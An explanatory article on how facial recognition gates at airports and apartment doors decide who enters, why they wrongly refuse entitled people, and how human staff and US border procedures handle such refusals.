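# Facial recognition at gates and doors, and human intervention when it refuses the right person

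## How a face scan decides who gets in

Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of a face are, and its operator treats a close enough likeness as proof that both show the same person. In the 1960s, an expert had to mark the features on each photograph by hand. Current systems date from about 2014, when developers turned to neural networks, programs that learn a task from very many examples, and accuracy rose steeply, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Airlines now use facial recognition to board passengers, border agencies use it to admit travellers, and some landlords use it to open the front doors of apartment buildings.

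A refusal is any case in which the system does not open the gate or door, or does not confirm the person, whatever the reason. A refusal is wrongful if the person was entitled to pass. An impostor is anyone who tries to pass without being entitled to, including people who mean no harm, such as a passenger who walks up to the wrong departure gate.

### From the camera to the lock

In May 2026 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, began testing eight electronic gates in Charlotte, North Carolina. Charlotte Douglas International Airport's *e-Gates Equal = Faster Security* describes how they work. A traveller inserts a driving licence, or lays a passport or phone on a reader. A camera takes a photo, software matches it to the document, the system checks a few other details such as boarding status, and the gate opens. The aviation reporter Sean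 Cudahy used the gates half a dozen times that summer, and it never took him more than a few seconds.

The process starts with enrolment, well before anyone reaches the gate or door. For a traveller, a passport office or licensing agency accepted a photo and put it on the document. A landlord with a face-scanning door has to collect a picture of each tenant. Every later comparison depends on that picture, and without a usable one, the gate or door will stay shut for that person however good the camera is.

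At the gate, a program called a detector searches the camera's view for a face, then straightens, crops and shrinks the image of it. Some systems also check the photo's quality and prompt the person to try again if it is blurred or if a cap or sunglasses hide part of the face.

People can try to fool the camera with a printed photo, a tablet screen or a silicone mask. To catch this, some gates run presentation attack detection, which is software, sometimes with extra sensors, that tests whether the face is real. Passive versions analyse the photo or video as it arrives. Active versions make a random change, such as altering the lighting or giving the person an instruction, and measure the response. The change is random so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) warn in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a US government study of face-based boarding,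 that such checks often increase failed matches because they sometimes flag a real face as a fake.

A neural network then turns the cropped face into a template, a list of numbers that software can compare with other such lists. The cropped picture is often only 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. They rarely train it on pictures from the place where it will be used.

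Comparing two templates takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a template had only two numbers, and the passport photo gave (3, 4), a live photo of the same traveller gave (4, 3), and a photo of a stranger gave (4, −3). On a graph, the traveller's two templates are about 1.4 units apart, while the stranger's is about 7.1 units from the passport photo's. Vendors keep their exact formulas secret, but they generally use either this kind of distance or the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows from the origin. The cosine of that angle is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96 for the traveller and (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0 for the stranger. Real templates have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same. The result, on a scale where higher means more alike, is the similarity score.

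These scores are easy to misread. Each vendor has its own scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100, in one case 0 to 19,000), so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two faces belong to one person. A low score can mean that the faces belong to different people or that one of the photos is poor, and the score alone doesn't show which. A refusal is therefore not enough for staff to conclude that they have caught an impostor.

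In the last step, the system checks whether the similarity score between two templates reaches the threshold the operator has set for treating them as the same person. If it does and the other checks pass, the gate opens. Otherwise it stays closed, and the traveller may get no explanation. Grother and colleagues note that when the software cannot extract a template during boarding, the system rejects the attempt, "possibly silently".

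### One stored face or many

Unlocking a phone by face is one-to-one matching, because the phone compares the live face with a single stored one, the owner's. The Charlotte traveller who inserts a driving licence goes through the same kind of check.

In one-to-many matching, the software searches a gallery of stored images for a match to a live face. A camera at an apartment entrance can work this way. "A successful match allows entry", according to GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office. People don't have to present a card, because the search identifies them. Face-based boarding works the same way, with a gallery of the people booked on the flight. Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a government service that runs these searches for airlines and airports, and for TSA's Touchless ID, a programme for travellers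 who want to leave their documents in their bags.

A search gives an impostor more chances to match somebody. At a typical threshold for access control, one random pair of strangers in 10,000 would match, so an impostor compared with a single stored face has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match rises to 1 − 0.9999^420, or about 4 percent, against 420 faces, the number of passengers that Grother and colleagues put on each of their simulated flights. It is over 98 percent against 42,000 faces, their figure for a central airport checkpoint.

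*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) points out that one-to-many systems therefore need higher thresholds than one-to-one systems to give the same security. The increase can be modest, because the highest score any stranger gets rises only slowly as the gallery grows. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is only slightly taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000. Identical twins are an exception because they score high enough against each other to match at almost any threshold.

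### Where to set the threshold

The software can fail to match two images of the same person, which is a false negative, or match images of two different people, which is a false positive. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

In this invented example, a face scanner at an apartment door gives scores from 0 to 100. Seven tenants score 96, 93, 91, 88, 84, 77 and 62, and the one who scores 62 has half their face in shadow. Three impostors score 81, 66 and 34.

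| Threshold | Tenants refused (false negatives) | Impostors admitted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | 2 (scores 81 and 66) |
| 75 | 1 (score 62) | 1 (score 81) |
| 90 | 4 (scores 88, 84, 77 and 62) | none |

No threshold gets all ten people right, because the impostor, who scored 81, outscored two of the tenants. A better camera or better software might separate the two groups' scores.

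The system's owner chooses the threshold, usually by starting from the vendor's recommendation and adjusting it after tests. At a boarding gate, a false positive could let a stowaway board. Grother and colleagues usually set their threshold so that only one in 3,333 searches of people not entitled to board would produce a match, and they treat whether that rate is too high or too low as a policy question. Owners of locked doors also tend to choose a threshold that makes unauthorised entry unlikely, and accept some wrongful refusals in exchange. How many depends heavily on the photographs and the software, but an owner who chooses a strict threshold knows it will shut out some of the right people and has good reason to plan for them.

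### Locked gates and watchlists

A boarding gate or an apartment door stays shut until the software finds a match. A watchlist system lets everyone in unless the software matches them to a gallery of people to keep out, such as known cheats at a casino. Grother and colleagues call the boarding gate a case of positive identification, since the operator expects to find the person in the gallery, and the casino a case of negative identification, since the operator expects not to.

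The same error has opposite effects in the two settings. At a boarding gate, a false negative stops an entitled passenger. A second try often fixes this; in a news release from NIST, the US standards institute, Patrick Grother gave the example of a phone that will not unlock. At a casino, a false negative lets in a banned cheat, while an innocent visitor is harmed by a false positive, when the system mistakes them for somebody on the list. A higher threshold therefore wrongly stops more entitled people at a locked gate but fewer at a casino door.

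A human usually intervenes at a locked gate only after it has refused someone, but can intervene before a refusal based on a watchlist match, because the match is only an alert until someone acts on it. Casino staff can take another photo and search again, or compare the two faces themselves, before they stop anyone. A venue gets this benefit only if it makes staff check first, rather than connecting the alert directly to a turnstile.

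### Who can step in

Gates and doors differ most, from the point of view of someone they have refused, in where the nearest useful human is. There are four basic arrangements:

- No human available. The system decides and there is nobody to ask, as at an apartment entrance at night with no one on the desk. The refused person needs a fallback, meaning another way to prove entitlement, such as a key or a code.
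- A human reachable remotely. Someone answers an intercom or a help line. They can do something about a refusal only if they can see who is at the door, look up the records and release the lock from where they sit.
- A human on site who handles refusals. The system admits most people unaided and staff deal with the rest. Passport gates work like this, and so does automated boarding, where an airline employee compares the passenger's face with an identity document.
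- A human who makes every decision with the system's advice. An officer at a desk sees the result of the face comparison, looks at the traveller and the document, and decides.

In the Charlotte trial, officers oversee the gates and help when needed instead of checking each traveller's ID (Axios, *Self-service TSA ID checks underway at Charlotte airport*, 2026). TSA estimates that the gates save about three seconds per passenger, and it can move the officers to bag checks and other work. Around Labor Day 2026, the agency brought the gates to Newark. The Points Guy reported that passengers there in the Touchless ID programme can get through the identity check without speaking to an officer. This is convenient for passengers whose faces match. If the scan fails to match someone, TSA promises that an officer will use the standard identity check instead, but how well that works depends on whether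 an officer is nearby and free.

Staff standing beside a gate may be unable to open it. In August 2025 CLEAR, a company that sells faster passage through airport security, was introducing its own gates with TSA. The company told reporters that it "cannot override TSA gate decisions, and does not manually open gates", according to Nextgov's *TSA, CLEAR rolling out biometric eGates at 3 U.S. airports* (2025). An override is a person's on-the-spot decision to let someone through despite a refusal. Presumably CLEAR's staff can fetch a TSA officer who can make one.

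Besides authority, a human reviewer needs training, independence, information, working tools and time, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD). To illustrate the need for time, it gives the example of an employee who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, which comes to 21 pages a minute. The guidance also lists catching a flight, attending an event and getting into a gym as cases where the decision may take effect before anyone can step in, as when a passenger's flight leaves before the refusal is overridden.

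Some operators who could override the system will not. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes operators who go along with a system because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to contradict it. In its follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks organisations to write the power to override into the task description, cap the workload for each shift, make the override button easy to reach and record every override.

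Staff do have some reason to be reluctant to overrule the scan, however. Grother and colleagues consider a visa-holder who wants to stay in the United States illegally and sends a confederate to board a flight in their place, so that the records show a departure. The researchers think the confederate, after failing the face match and asking airline staff for help, would probably get on. To the staff, this looks exactly like a wrongful refusal. To tell the two apart, they need something to check the person against, such as a passport or a passenger list, and some skill at comparing faces, which varies a good deal from person to person.

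## Why the system refuses people who are entitled to enter

A wrongful refusal can begin long before the traveller reaches the gate. Grother and colleagues (2021) follow face-based boarding from the airline's passenger list to the comparison of two templates, and describe what can go wrong at each step. Most published accuracy figures include only mistakes in comparing faces, which come near the end of that process, so this section covers the earlier mistakes first.

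### No photo, or the wrong record

For flights leaving the United States, the border agency builds the gallery from photos it already holds of people on the airline's passenger list. It may have no photo of a first-time visitor, someone born in the United States who travels on a foreign passport, or someone who does not need a visa because of a trade agreement. Sometimes the agency has a photo but does not find it, because a typing error or a name change after marriage keeps the passenger list from matching its records. Sometimes it finds the photo, but the picture is too poor for the software to make a template from it.

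If the system has no stored photo of a passenger, the live face matches nobody, which looks like a failed match to the passenger and the gate agent. Grother and colleagues expect most flights to have no such passengers. An agency could count them by checking passenger lists against its stored photos.

The National Academies' *Accuracy of Facial Recognition*, part of a guide for airports, considers a passenger who never enrolled in a face-scanning programme. The system will reject that passenger, but the rejection "is not false", because the software correctly finds no match. The refusal is still wrongful if the passenger has a valid ticket. A tenant whose landlord has not yet added their picture to the system would be in the same position at the front door. Neither better matching software nor a second try would help either of them.

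### The camera gets no usable picture

In June 2019, Grother watched passengers board using facial recognition at five US airports. Some cameras did not take a picture, and others took one only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. One camera was more than five feet above the floor, and children stood on tiptoe unprompted to get their faces in front of it, which sometimes worked.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which matching should work. The envelope allows the head to turn left or right, or point up or down, by no more than 5 degrees, and to lean no more than 8 degrees from upright. A tall person looking down at a fixed camera, or a child looking up at it, can easily exceed these limits. Good software often works in much worse conditions. In one demonstration, leading algorithms (the matching programs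 that developers send to NIST) took a photo of Grother in full profile and found his portrait among those of 12 million other people. But outside the envelope, a successful match depends on the software and on luck.

Light is harder to control in an airport than in a laboratory. Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions* reports on an online seminar by HID, which sells cameras for airport gates and so has a commercial interest in the subject. HID showed a photo of sunlight flooding a checkpoint at New York's JFK airport. Glare like that can spoil every picture for ten minutes, until the sun moves. Passengers also crowd together, putting two or three faces in one frame.

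The same article describes a traveller in Indonesia whom three automated passport gates refused a total of five times. The camera detected two faces because his T-shirt had David Bowie's face on it, and the gates allow only one person through at a time. HID's Matthew Insley argued that the gates had worked correctly, which is fair as far as the camera is concerned. Covering the shirt would presumably have solved the problem, but the message on the screen was to consult an official, and none was there.

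Gates differ in how they handle a poor photo. In *NIST Symposium*, slides from 2024, Grother, Ngan and Watson contrast two designs. One camera has no face detector or quality check, so it never fails to take a photo, but more of its photos fail to match later. The other rejects poor photos at the start, so it records more failed captures and fewer failed matches. A buyer who compares the two by match rates alone will think the second is better, even if both turn away the same number of people.

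### The software takes a real face for a fake

Presentation attack detection, the check for masks and printed photos, also refuses some people who are entitled to enter. In 2023 NIST published tests of 82 such programs from 45 developers. According to the 2024 slides by Grother and colleagues, none detected every type of attack well, but combining several improved accuracy. An owner who wants broad protection therefore has a reason to run more than one. But if a flag from any one of them is enough to stop a traveller, each added program makes it more likely that an honest traveller will be stopped. In the boarding study, Grother and colleagues suggest that these checks may be better suited to arrivals than to departures.

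### The score falls short

Even with two usable pictures, the system can score them below the threshold because the person looks too different in each. People age, change their hair, wear make-up or injure their faces, and a shadow or a bad angle can have the same effect.

Newer software tolerates much more of this. Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly.

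Facial recognition still has trouble with people who have grown up since their stored photo was taken. NIST used photos taken at least ten years after the stored ones to search a gallery of 1.6 million people. Among people whose stored photo dated from their early teens, an algorithm from the company Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. It did best on people aged 30 to 60, and some other companies' algorithms did much better overall. An airline's task is easier because its gallery is far smaller. The problem is also smaller at borders because many countries issue children passports that expire sooner than adults' do. Photos in a landlord's gallery don't expire unless the landlord sets a date, so a child who moves in at 12 could still be relying on the same picture at 20.

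### Look-alikes

The gates at Mumbai airport turned away identical twin brothers who were using Digi Yatra, India's programme for passing through airports by face, and a video about it spread on Instagram in early January 2026. Rai (2026), in *Twins mistaken for one by Digi Yatra, stopped at Mumbai airport gates*, reports that the system took them for a single person, although each had registered separately. One brother gives a slightly different account in the video, saying that the gate showed "access denied" after detecting more than one person. The brothers had to join the ordinary security queue. Digi Yatra's officials contacted them to help, but did not say whether they would change anything for other twins.

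What happened inside the system is not public. Each brother's face may have matched both brothers' records, and the system accepted neither match. Changing the threshold would not have helped with identical twins.

Grother estimates that 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins, or about three people on a flight of 420. Twins matter here only if both are in the same gallery, but twins do travel together and live at the same address. Other siblings can look nearly as similar to an algorithm. When NIST searched 12 million police photos with a picture of the sister of Mei Ngan, one of its researchers, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with a weak score.

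A system can also refuse someone because it has mistaken a stranger for them. Suppose the software matches passenger A to passenger B's record, and A boards as B. When B arrives a few minutes later, some systems will refuse B because they have already recorded B as boarded. Grother saw mismatches of this kind during the 2019 visits. Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy for low scores, would make these mismatches more common.

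### What the 2021 boarding study measured

Grother and colleagues simulated 567 departing flights to find out how often the matching step fails. Each flight had a gallery of 420 people, a reasonable load for a large twin-aisle jet. The gallery photos came from earlier arrivals in the United States, and the researchers searched them with photos taken at departures in 2018 and early 2019. They filled each gallery with people whose travel documents came from the same part of the world. Passengers on real flights also tend to share a region, and this grouping makes the test harder because people from the same region are easier to confuse with each other.

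The researchers tested 29 algorithms from 2018 to 2021, so the results are out of date. The table gives the percentage of entitled travellers whom three of the algorithms missed on a single scan. These three show the range among the better algorithms.

| Algorithm | 420 people, one photo each | 420 people, about six photos each | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 (February 2021) | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
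| CloudWalk (February 2021) | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.43% |
| NEC-3 (October 2018) | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |

On a flight of 420 passengers with one stored photo each, VisionLabs-10 would refuse an average of 0.5 passengers, or one every second flight, and NEC-3 would refuse about five. With several photos each, VisionLabs-10 would refuse 0.08, or one every 12 flights, and NEC-3 about four. Extra photos help because a traveller needs to resemble only one of them. They help foreign visitors most, because the US agency adds their recent border photos to its galleries but not those of US citizens.

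The choice of software mattered more than anything else. An algorithm that NEC submitted only four months before NEC-3 missed 18.85 percent of travellers with one stored photo. A 2007 US law requires the government to verify 97 percent of foreign visitors' departures. A system could meet that standard and still fail to recognise about 13 people on every full flight.

For the checkpoint gallery of 42,000 people, the researchers raised the threshold to keep the false positive rate the same, and as a result, some entitled travellers no longer matched. Miss rates were often about three times as high as for a single flight. If all 42,000 people went through once, CloudWalk's miss rate of 0.43 percent would mean about 180 refusals.

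The study also reports how many flights boarded without a miss, which gives a rough test of whether errors fall evenly. If each passenger independently had a 0.13 percent chance of a miss, the chance of a flight with none would be 0.9987^420, or about 58 percent, which is 328 of the 567 flights. With VisionLabs-10, 428 flights boarded without a miss. With several photos per person, the expected number under independence is 521, and the actual number was 545. For NEC-3 with one photo, the expected number is 2, and the actual number was 66.

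More error-free flights than expected, for the same total number of errors, could mean that errors bunch together on certain flights, or that fewer people per flight had a departure photo to search with than assumed. According to the researchers, *at most* 420 people in each gallery had one. If the true average was about 216, independent errors would leave 428 error-free flights for VisionLabs-10, which is exactly what happened. For NEC-3, the same assumption gives 34, about half of the actual 66. The results therefore hint at bunching for NEC-3, the older algorithm, but give no good evidence of it for VisionLabs-10.

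### Accuracy since then

NIST continually tests new algorithms, and the best ones keep improving. Rank One Computing's 2018 algorithm missed 31 percent of people in a gallery of 1.6 million, while its 2023 algorithm missed less than 0.3 percent, according to the 2024 slides. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm had made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 one in NIST's test of searching with visa and border photos.

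Some products rank far below the leading algorithms. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that an algorithm from Entrust, a large identity company, ranked 178th for one-to-one matching of visa and border photos in January 2026, up from 289th for its predecessor. A rank does not show how much the algorithms' errors differ, and one ranked 178th may be adequate for a front door. Still, the leading algorithm's results are weak evidence of how well a gate running a different one will work.

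In the June 2026 talk, Grother said that a face recognition search will succeed 100 percent of the time under certain conditions. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, the person must be in the database with an unmanipulated photo that is not too old, and the new picture must fall more or less within the capture envelope. Even then, Grother made exceptions for twins, covered faces, attacks, differences between groups and the details of the application. Liguori's summary of the talk in *Session 1* (2026) gives the success rate as about 100 percent "but only when everything lines up".

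Those conditions rule out most of the causes of refusal described above. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Matching is close to a solved problem for an adult with a recent photo and a well-placed camera. People who don't fit that description make up a growing share of the remaining refusals.

### Differences between groups

False negatives and false positives vary between groups for different reasons and by very different amounts, and press reports often mix them up.

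False negatives are the smaller of the two problems. In the 2024 slides, one competitive US algorithm's false non-match rate ranges from 0.16 percent for people born in the best-served country to 0.54 percent for people born in the worst-served. The slides also show higher rates for women and for Africans and African Americans, though the most accurate algorithms generally have the smallest gaps. In the boarding study, the gap between the sexes often came to one extra miss per flight among the women, and Grother and colleagues did not know the cause. Age makes the biggest difference, as the figures for teenagers show. Men are easier to recognise than women except in their teens, when the pattern reverses.

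Much of the effect of skin tone comes from photography. Dark skin reflects less light, so its shiny spots contrast strongly with the rest of the face. Many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, too few to capture the whole range, and the darker areas lose detail that the software needs. Very fair skin can be over-exposed. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists both problems, along with cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people, as examples of how poor photography raises false negatives for particular groups. The owner of a gate can change the lamps and the camera without waiting for better software. NIST's rates do not directly measure the effect of skin tone, because its databases record country of birth instead.

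False positive rates vary far more between groups, by a factor of up to 1,000, even when the photos are excellent. A common explanation is that an algorithm trained on few faces from a group is worse at telling members of that group apart. Grother reports that one algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. Rates are also higher for women, the old and the very young.

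The gaps can be even wider in searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm with about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. This is partly because the test gallery held over three times as many East Asian women, so there were more people to confuse them with. But another algorithm searching the same gallery kept the false positive rate for every group within three times the rate for Eastern European women.

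A false positive at a locked gate usually lets somebody in, but false positives also contribute to wrongful refusals in two ways. First, they cause mix-ups like the one between passengers A and B. In the boarding study, one Canon algorithm had a false positive rate near 1 in 333 for Asian women, high enough to cause one or two mix-ups on a flight full of them. Second, they can lead an owner to raise the threshold. NIST explains that a system normally uses one threshold for everybody, because it cannot adjust the threshold to whoever is in the picture. An owner who raises it to protect the group with the most false positives will also wrongly refuse more people in every other group.

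### Why a gate can do worse than a laboratory test

NIST's tests use existing photos and leave out anyone the camera failed to photograph and anyone with no photo in the gallery. The boarding study did not run presentation attack detection or compare cameras, which Grother called "an influential variable" in NIST's news release about the study.

The photos may also have been too easy to match. During the trial that produced them, airline staff sent some passengers who were very tall, very short or travelling with children to be checked by hand. If those people are missing from the collection, the software was not tested on some of the hardest cases. NIST also cannot confirm that any airport uses the algorithms it tested, because developers send it prototypes.

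The other steps can cause many more refusals than the matching software. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 percent of passengers have no usable stored photo, the camera fails on 1 percent, the check for fakes wrongly stops 0.2 percent, and the matching software misses 0.13 percent, as VisionLabs-10 did in testing. Then 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.9987, or 98.2 percent, get through on the first try. On a flight of 420, that is about eight refusals, compared with about one every two flights from matching errors alone.

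Other differences could make wrongful refusals less common at a real gate than in the study. The study's gallery photos came from arrivals halls and were worse than the passport and visa portraits that a real gallery often includes. Cameras have probably improved since 2019. The study also counted a single attempt, while passengers at a real gate can try again. Grother and colleagues list these points and recommend that authorities measure their own systems on site. This is difficult because nobody at a working gate knows for certain which of the refused people were impostors.

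### Who gets refused, and how often

If the system refuses 1 percent of entitled people and every impostor, and one attempt in 10,000 comes from an impostor, then about 99 percent of the people it refuses are entitled to enter. Out of 10,000 attempts, entitled people make 9,999, and the system refuses about 100 of them, along with the one impostor.

This result depends on the assumed rates of impostors and wrongful refusals. One impostor per 10,000 attempts is a guess, although Grother and colleagues also expect impostors to be a very small percentage. If impostors made one attempt in 100, only half of the refused people would be entitled to enter. If impostors still made one attempt in 10,000 but better software wrongly refused only 0.13 percent of entitled people, 93 percent of the refused people would be entitled. At 0.02 percent, two in three would be. As failed matches become rarer,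 a refusal becomes better evidence of an impostor, but only if problems with missing photos, glare and T-shirts also become rarer.

In the second example, a tenant who comes in through a front door twice a day makes 730 entries a year, so a refusal rate of 1 percent means about seven refusals a year. If a second try had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the tenant would be refused twice in a row only about once in 14 years, and retries would nearly solve the problem.

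Someone the system has wrongly refused once is more likely to be refused again, because most causes of these errors stay with the person. In a hypothetical building with 100 tenants and an average refusal rate of about 1 percent, the system might refuse 95 tenants on 0.2 percent of attempts and the other five on 16 percent. Those five might be a teenager with an old photo and some people whose faces the camera captures poorly.

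| | Refusals a year, one try per entry | Refusals a year after two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenant at 1% | 7.3 | 0.07 |
| Each of the 95 tenants at 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| Each of the 5 tenants at 16% | 117 | 19 |

The five tenants' refusals barely show in the average. Even with a second try, each of them fails to get in 19 times a year. Across the building, 13 percent of people who fail once will fail again, compared with 1 percent if errors were spread evenly across tenants. The real figure could well be higher, because the table treats each tenant's tries as independent, but someone who tries again three seconds later has the same face, the same stored photo and usually the same light.

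The traveller in the Bowie T-shirt is an extreme case. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, five failures in a row would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening, but with the T-shirt in view they were practically certain.

A second try is still worth offering, since it takes seconds and can succeed if the person blinked or turned their head the first time. Further tries help the entitled person less and give an impostor more chances to match somebody. The National Academies advise that the system raise an alarm after a series of failed attempts, so that a person can step in. The gates in Indonesia did direct the traveller to find someone who could help.

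## Airport boarding and border gates

Whether a refused traveller can find someone to help depends on how the airline, the airport and the border agency divide the work. The US government had to explain its arrangement for international flights in the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), a regulation that took effect on 26 December 2025.

The regulation lets the department photograph every foreign traveller who enters or leaves the country. Previously it could scan departing travellers only in pilot schemes, at no more than 15 air and sea ports, and it had to exempt children under 14 and people over 79. Those age exemptions still apply to fingerprints but no longer to photos. The department will therefore photograph more children, whom matching software recognises less reliably than adults.

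### Boarding a flight out of the United States

The airline sends its passenger list to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. CBP's matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, gathers photos the government already holds of those passengers from passport and visa applications, immigration files and earlier border inspections. The service makes a template from each photo, and these templates form the gallery for that flight.

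At the gate, a camera photographs each passenger. The camera may belong to the airline or the airport, but it has to meet CBP's technical standards. It sends the photo to the Traveler Verification Service, which searches the gallery and returns "match" or "no match", along with a code that stands for the passenger. CBP shares no other personal information with the airline. This protects privacy but presumably leaves the gate agent with little idea why a search failed.

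After a match, the passenger boards, on some airlines without showing a boarding pass. The match serves two legal purposes, because airlines must check that the person presenting a travel document is its rightful holder, and the government must record the departures of foreign visitors.

Supporters' frequent argument that face scans save time is stronger for arrivals than for departures. In its estimates for 2017 to 2029, the department counts travellers arriving by air and sea among those who benefit from cost savings, and departing air passengers among those who bear costs. It expects the programme to cost between $587 million and $722 million more than it saves, and lists quicker turnaround of aircraft only as a possible benefit once the system is complete.

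The main reason to scan departing passengers is security, but the department could not put a dollar value on that benefit. It estimates that about 854,000 foreign visitors, or 3.67 percent of those due to leave in the 2022 fiscal year, overstayed. Exit scans give it a more reliable record of who has left. They can also expose someone travelling on another person's passport, and during the pilots they helped CBP document hundreds of people who had been in the country without being admitted. But a "no match" alone does not identify an impostor, because a legitimate passenger with a bad photo gets the same result.

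### When the search finds no match

The airline's gate agent is the first to handle a failed match. The agent scans the boarding pass and compares the passenger with the passport, as agents did before there were cameras, and can then let the passenger board. This is a relatively good override because the agent is already at the gate, has the power to board people, and has a photo to check the passenger against.

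Meanwhile, CBP's outbound enforcement teams get an alert on their phones. CBP does not usually station officers at departure gates, so a team that receives an alert has to decide whether to come. The gate agent can also call CBP. The Department of Homeland Security is not quite consistent about when agents do this. In one reply to public comments it writes that airlines don't have to call, and in another that they will if they doubt the passport or the person holding it. Airlines otherwise follow their own policies, so what happens to a refused passenger may vary by airline.

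An officer who comes to the gate can examine the passport, ask questions and take fingerprints. If nothing is wrong, the passenger boards. An officer who finds something of concern in the passenger's records may take the passenger away for further questioning. A wrongful refusal can therefore lead to an inspection that a passenger with a better photo would have avoided.

The department describes referrals to an officer as rare, but it acknowledges that mismatches have caused improper delays and "other adverse consequences" for some travellers. Even rare errors can affect many people, because CBP has scanned people entering and leaving the country more than a billion times, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics move beyond traveler passport checks in UK, India*. If 2 percent of a billion scans failed and one failure in 1,000 led to an improper delay, 20,000 travellers would be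 delayed.

The weak point in this procedure is timing, because boarding is the last check before the aircraft leaves. If the agent has doubts and the nearest officers are at the other end of the terminal, the passenger may miss the flight even though no one decided that they should. The department's redress programme cannot delay the departure, though it can review the case later.

Agents can avoid some of these problems by not using the camera. They may check families with children and people with disabilities by hand, and they board everyone that way if the equipment breaks down. The department does not treat travellers as having broken the rules if a technical failure leaves them without a face match.

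Two other points in the same airport have a stronger fallback. If the face match fails at the security checkpoint, a TSA officer does the standard identity check instead. In the arrivals hall, a CBP officer decides whether to admit each traveller and has a fingerprint reader in the booth. In both places a refused traveller deals with a government officer, whereas at the departure gate they deal with an airline employee who is also trying to get a plane out on time.

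### What the 98 percent match rate means

The Department of Homeland Security says its system matches more than 98 percent of travellers, and cites two sources. One is a 2019 NIST report on how accuracy differs between groups, which is weak evidence of how a working gate performs because it is based on laboratory testing. The other, CBP's internal analysis, is directly relevant. It found that the share of travellers the system correctly matches, called the true acceptance rate, was at least 98 percent for every mode of travel, above CBP's minimum of 97 percent.

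On a flight of 420 people, a 2 percent failure rate would send about eight passengers to the agent. In NIST's boarding simulation, the best algorithms missed fewer than one passenger per flight of that size. The difference is consistent with missing photos and poor pictures causing most failures. The department names missing photos as a main factor, and also lists people travelling on military orders among the groups who may have none.

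The department objects to this kind of subtraction. When a member of the public subtracted the match rate from 100 percent to get the error rate, the department replied with a passage from NIST's boarding study that calls the method naive. The method assumes that the camera photographed everybody, and it ignores passengers who fail once and succeed on another try. The objection is fair, but it doesn't clearly help the department, because successful second tries would bring the number of refusals below eight, while passengers the camera failed to photograph would push it up. A gate manager needs to know how many people still need the agent after all their tries, which the match rate doesn't measure.

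The false acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. CBP estimates it at 0.02 percent and sets a limit of 0.1 percent "of all in-scope travelers", meaning the foreign travellers the earlier rules covered. Taken literally, 0.02 percent means the system matches one traveller in 5,000 to the wrong person's record, or about one on every 12 flights of 420 travellers. If the figure is instead a share of impostors, one impostor in 5,000 gets through, which would be a far smaller problem because impostors are so uncommon.

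Some of the department's other assurances are too strong. It says that facial hair, hairstyle, make-up and changes in weight do not affect whether a traveller can be matched. Good software does tolerate such changes, but the UK government's *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists a changed appearance as a common reason gates reject people.

The department also reports no measurable difference in match rates by age, sex or nationality, which is evidence against large gaps between nationalities. But CBP does not record race and uses citizenship instead, so its tests could miss a difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned citizens of the same country. If missing photos account for most failures, they could also hide a small difference in how well the software recognises each group.

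CBP has at least worked on the right causes of failed matches. It now chooses better photos for its galleries, uses some cameras with several lenses for people of different heights, and shows travellers feedback while they pose.

### Declining the scan

US citizens can decline to have their photo taken. They tell the gate agent or a CBP officer, who checks their passport by hand, just as after a failed match. Foreign travellers have no general right to decline, and the regulation treats permanent residents as foreign. If they refuse, CBP may find them inadmissible or in breach of their immigration status. CBP makes exceptions for religion or disability case by case.

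Most of the 320 public comments on the proposal opposed it, and some questioned whether citizens really have a choice. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledges that some locations lacked adequate signs and may not have told travellers about the leaflet that explains the programme. It also knows of citizens who allege that staff sent them for extra inspection, or told them they could not board, because they had declined facial recognition.

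The manual check may be slower, and a passenger who first learns about the camera at the front of a boarding queue, with other people waiting behind, has strong reasons to go along with it. Better signs would help, but only if gate staff treat declining as routine. Practice with passengers who decline would also prepare staff for those the system refuses, since both need the same passport check.

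### Britain's passport-free gates

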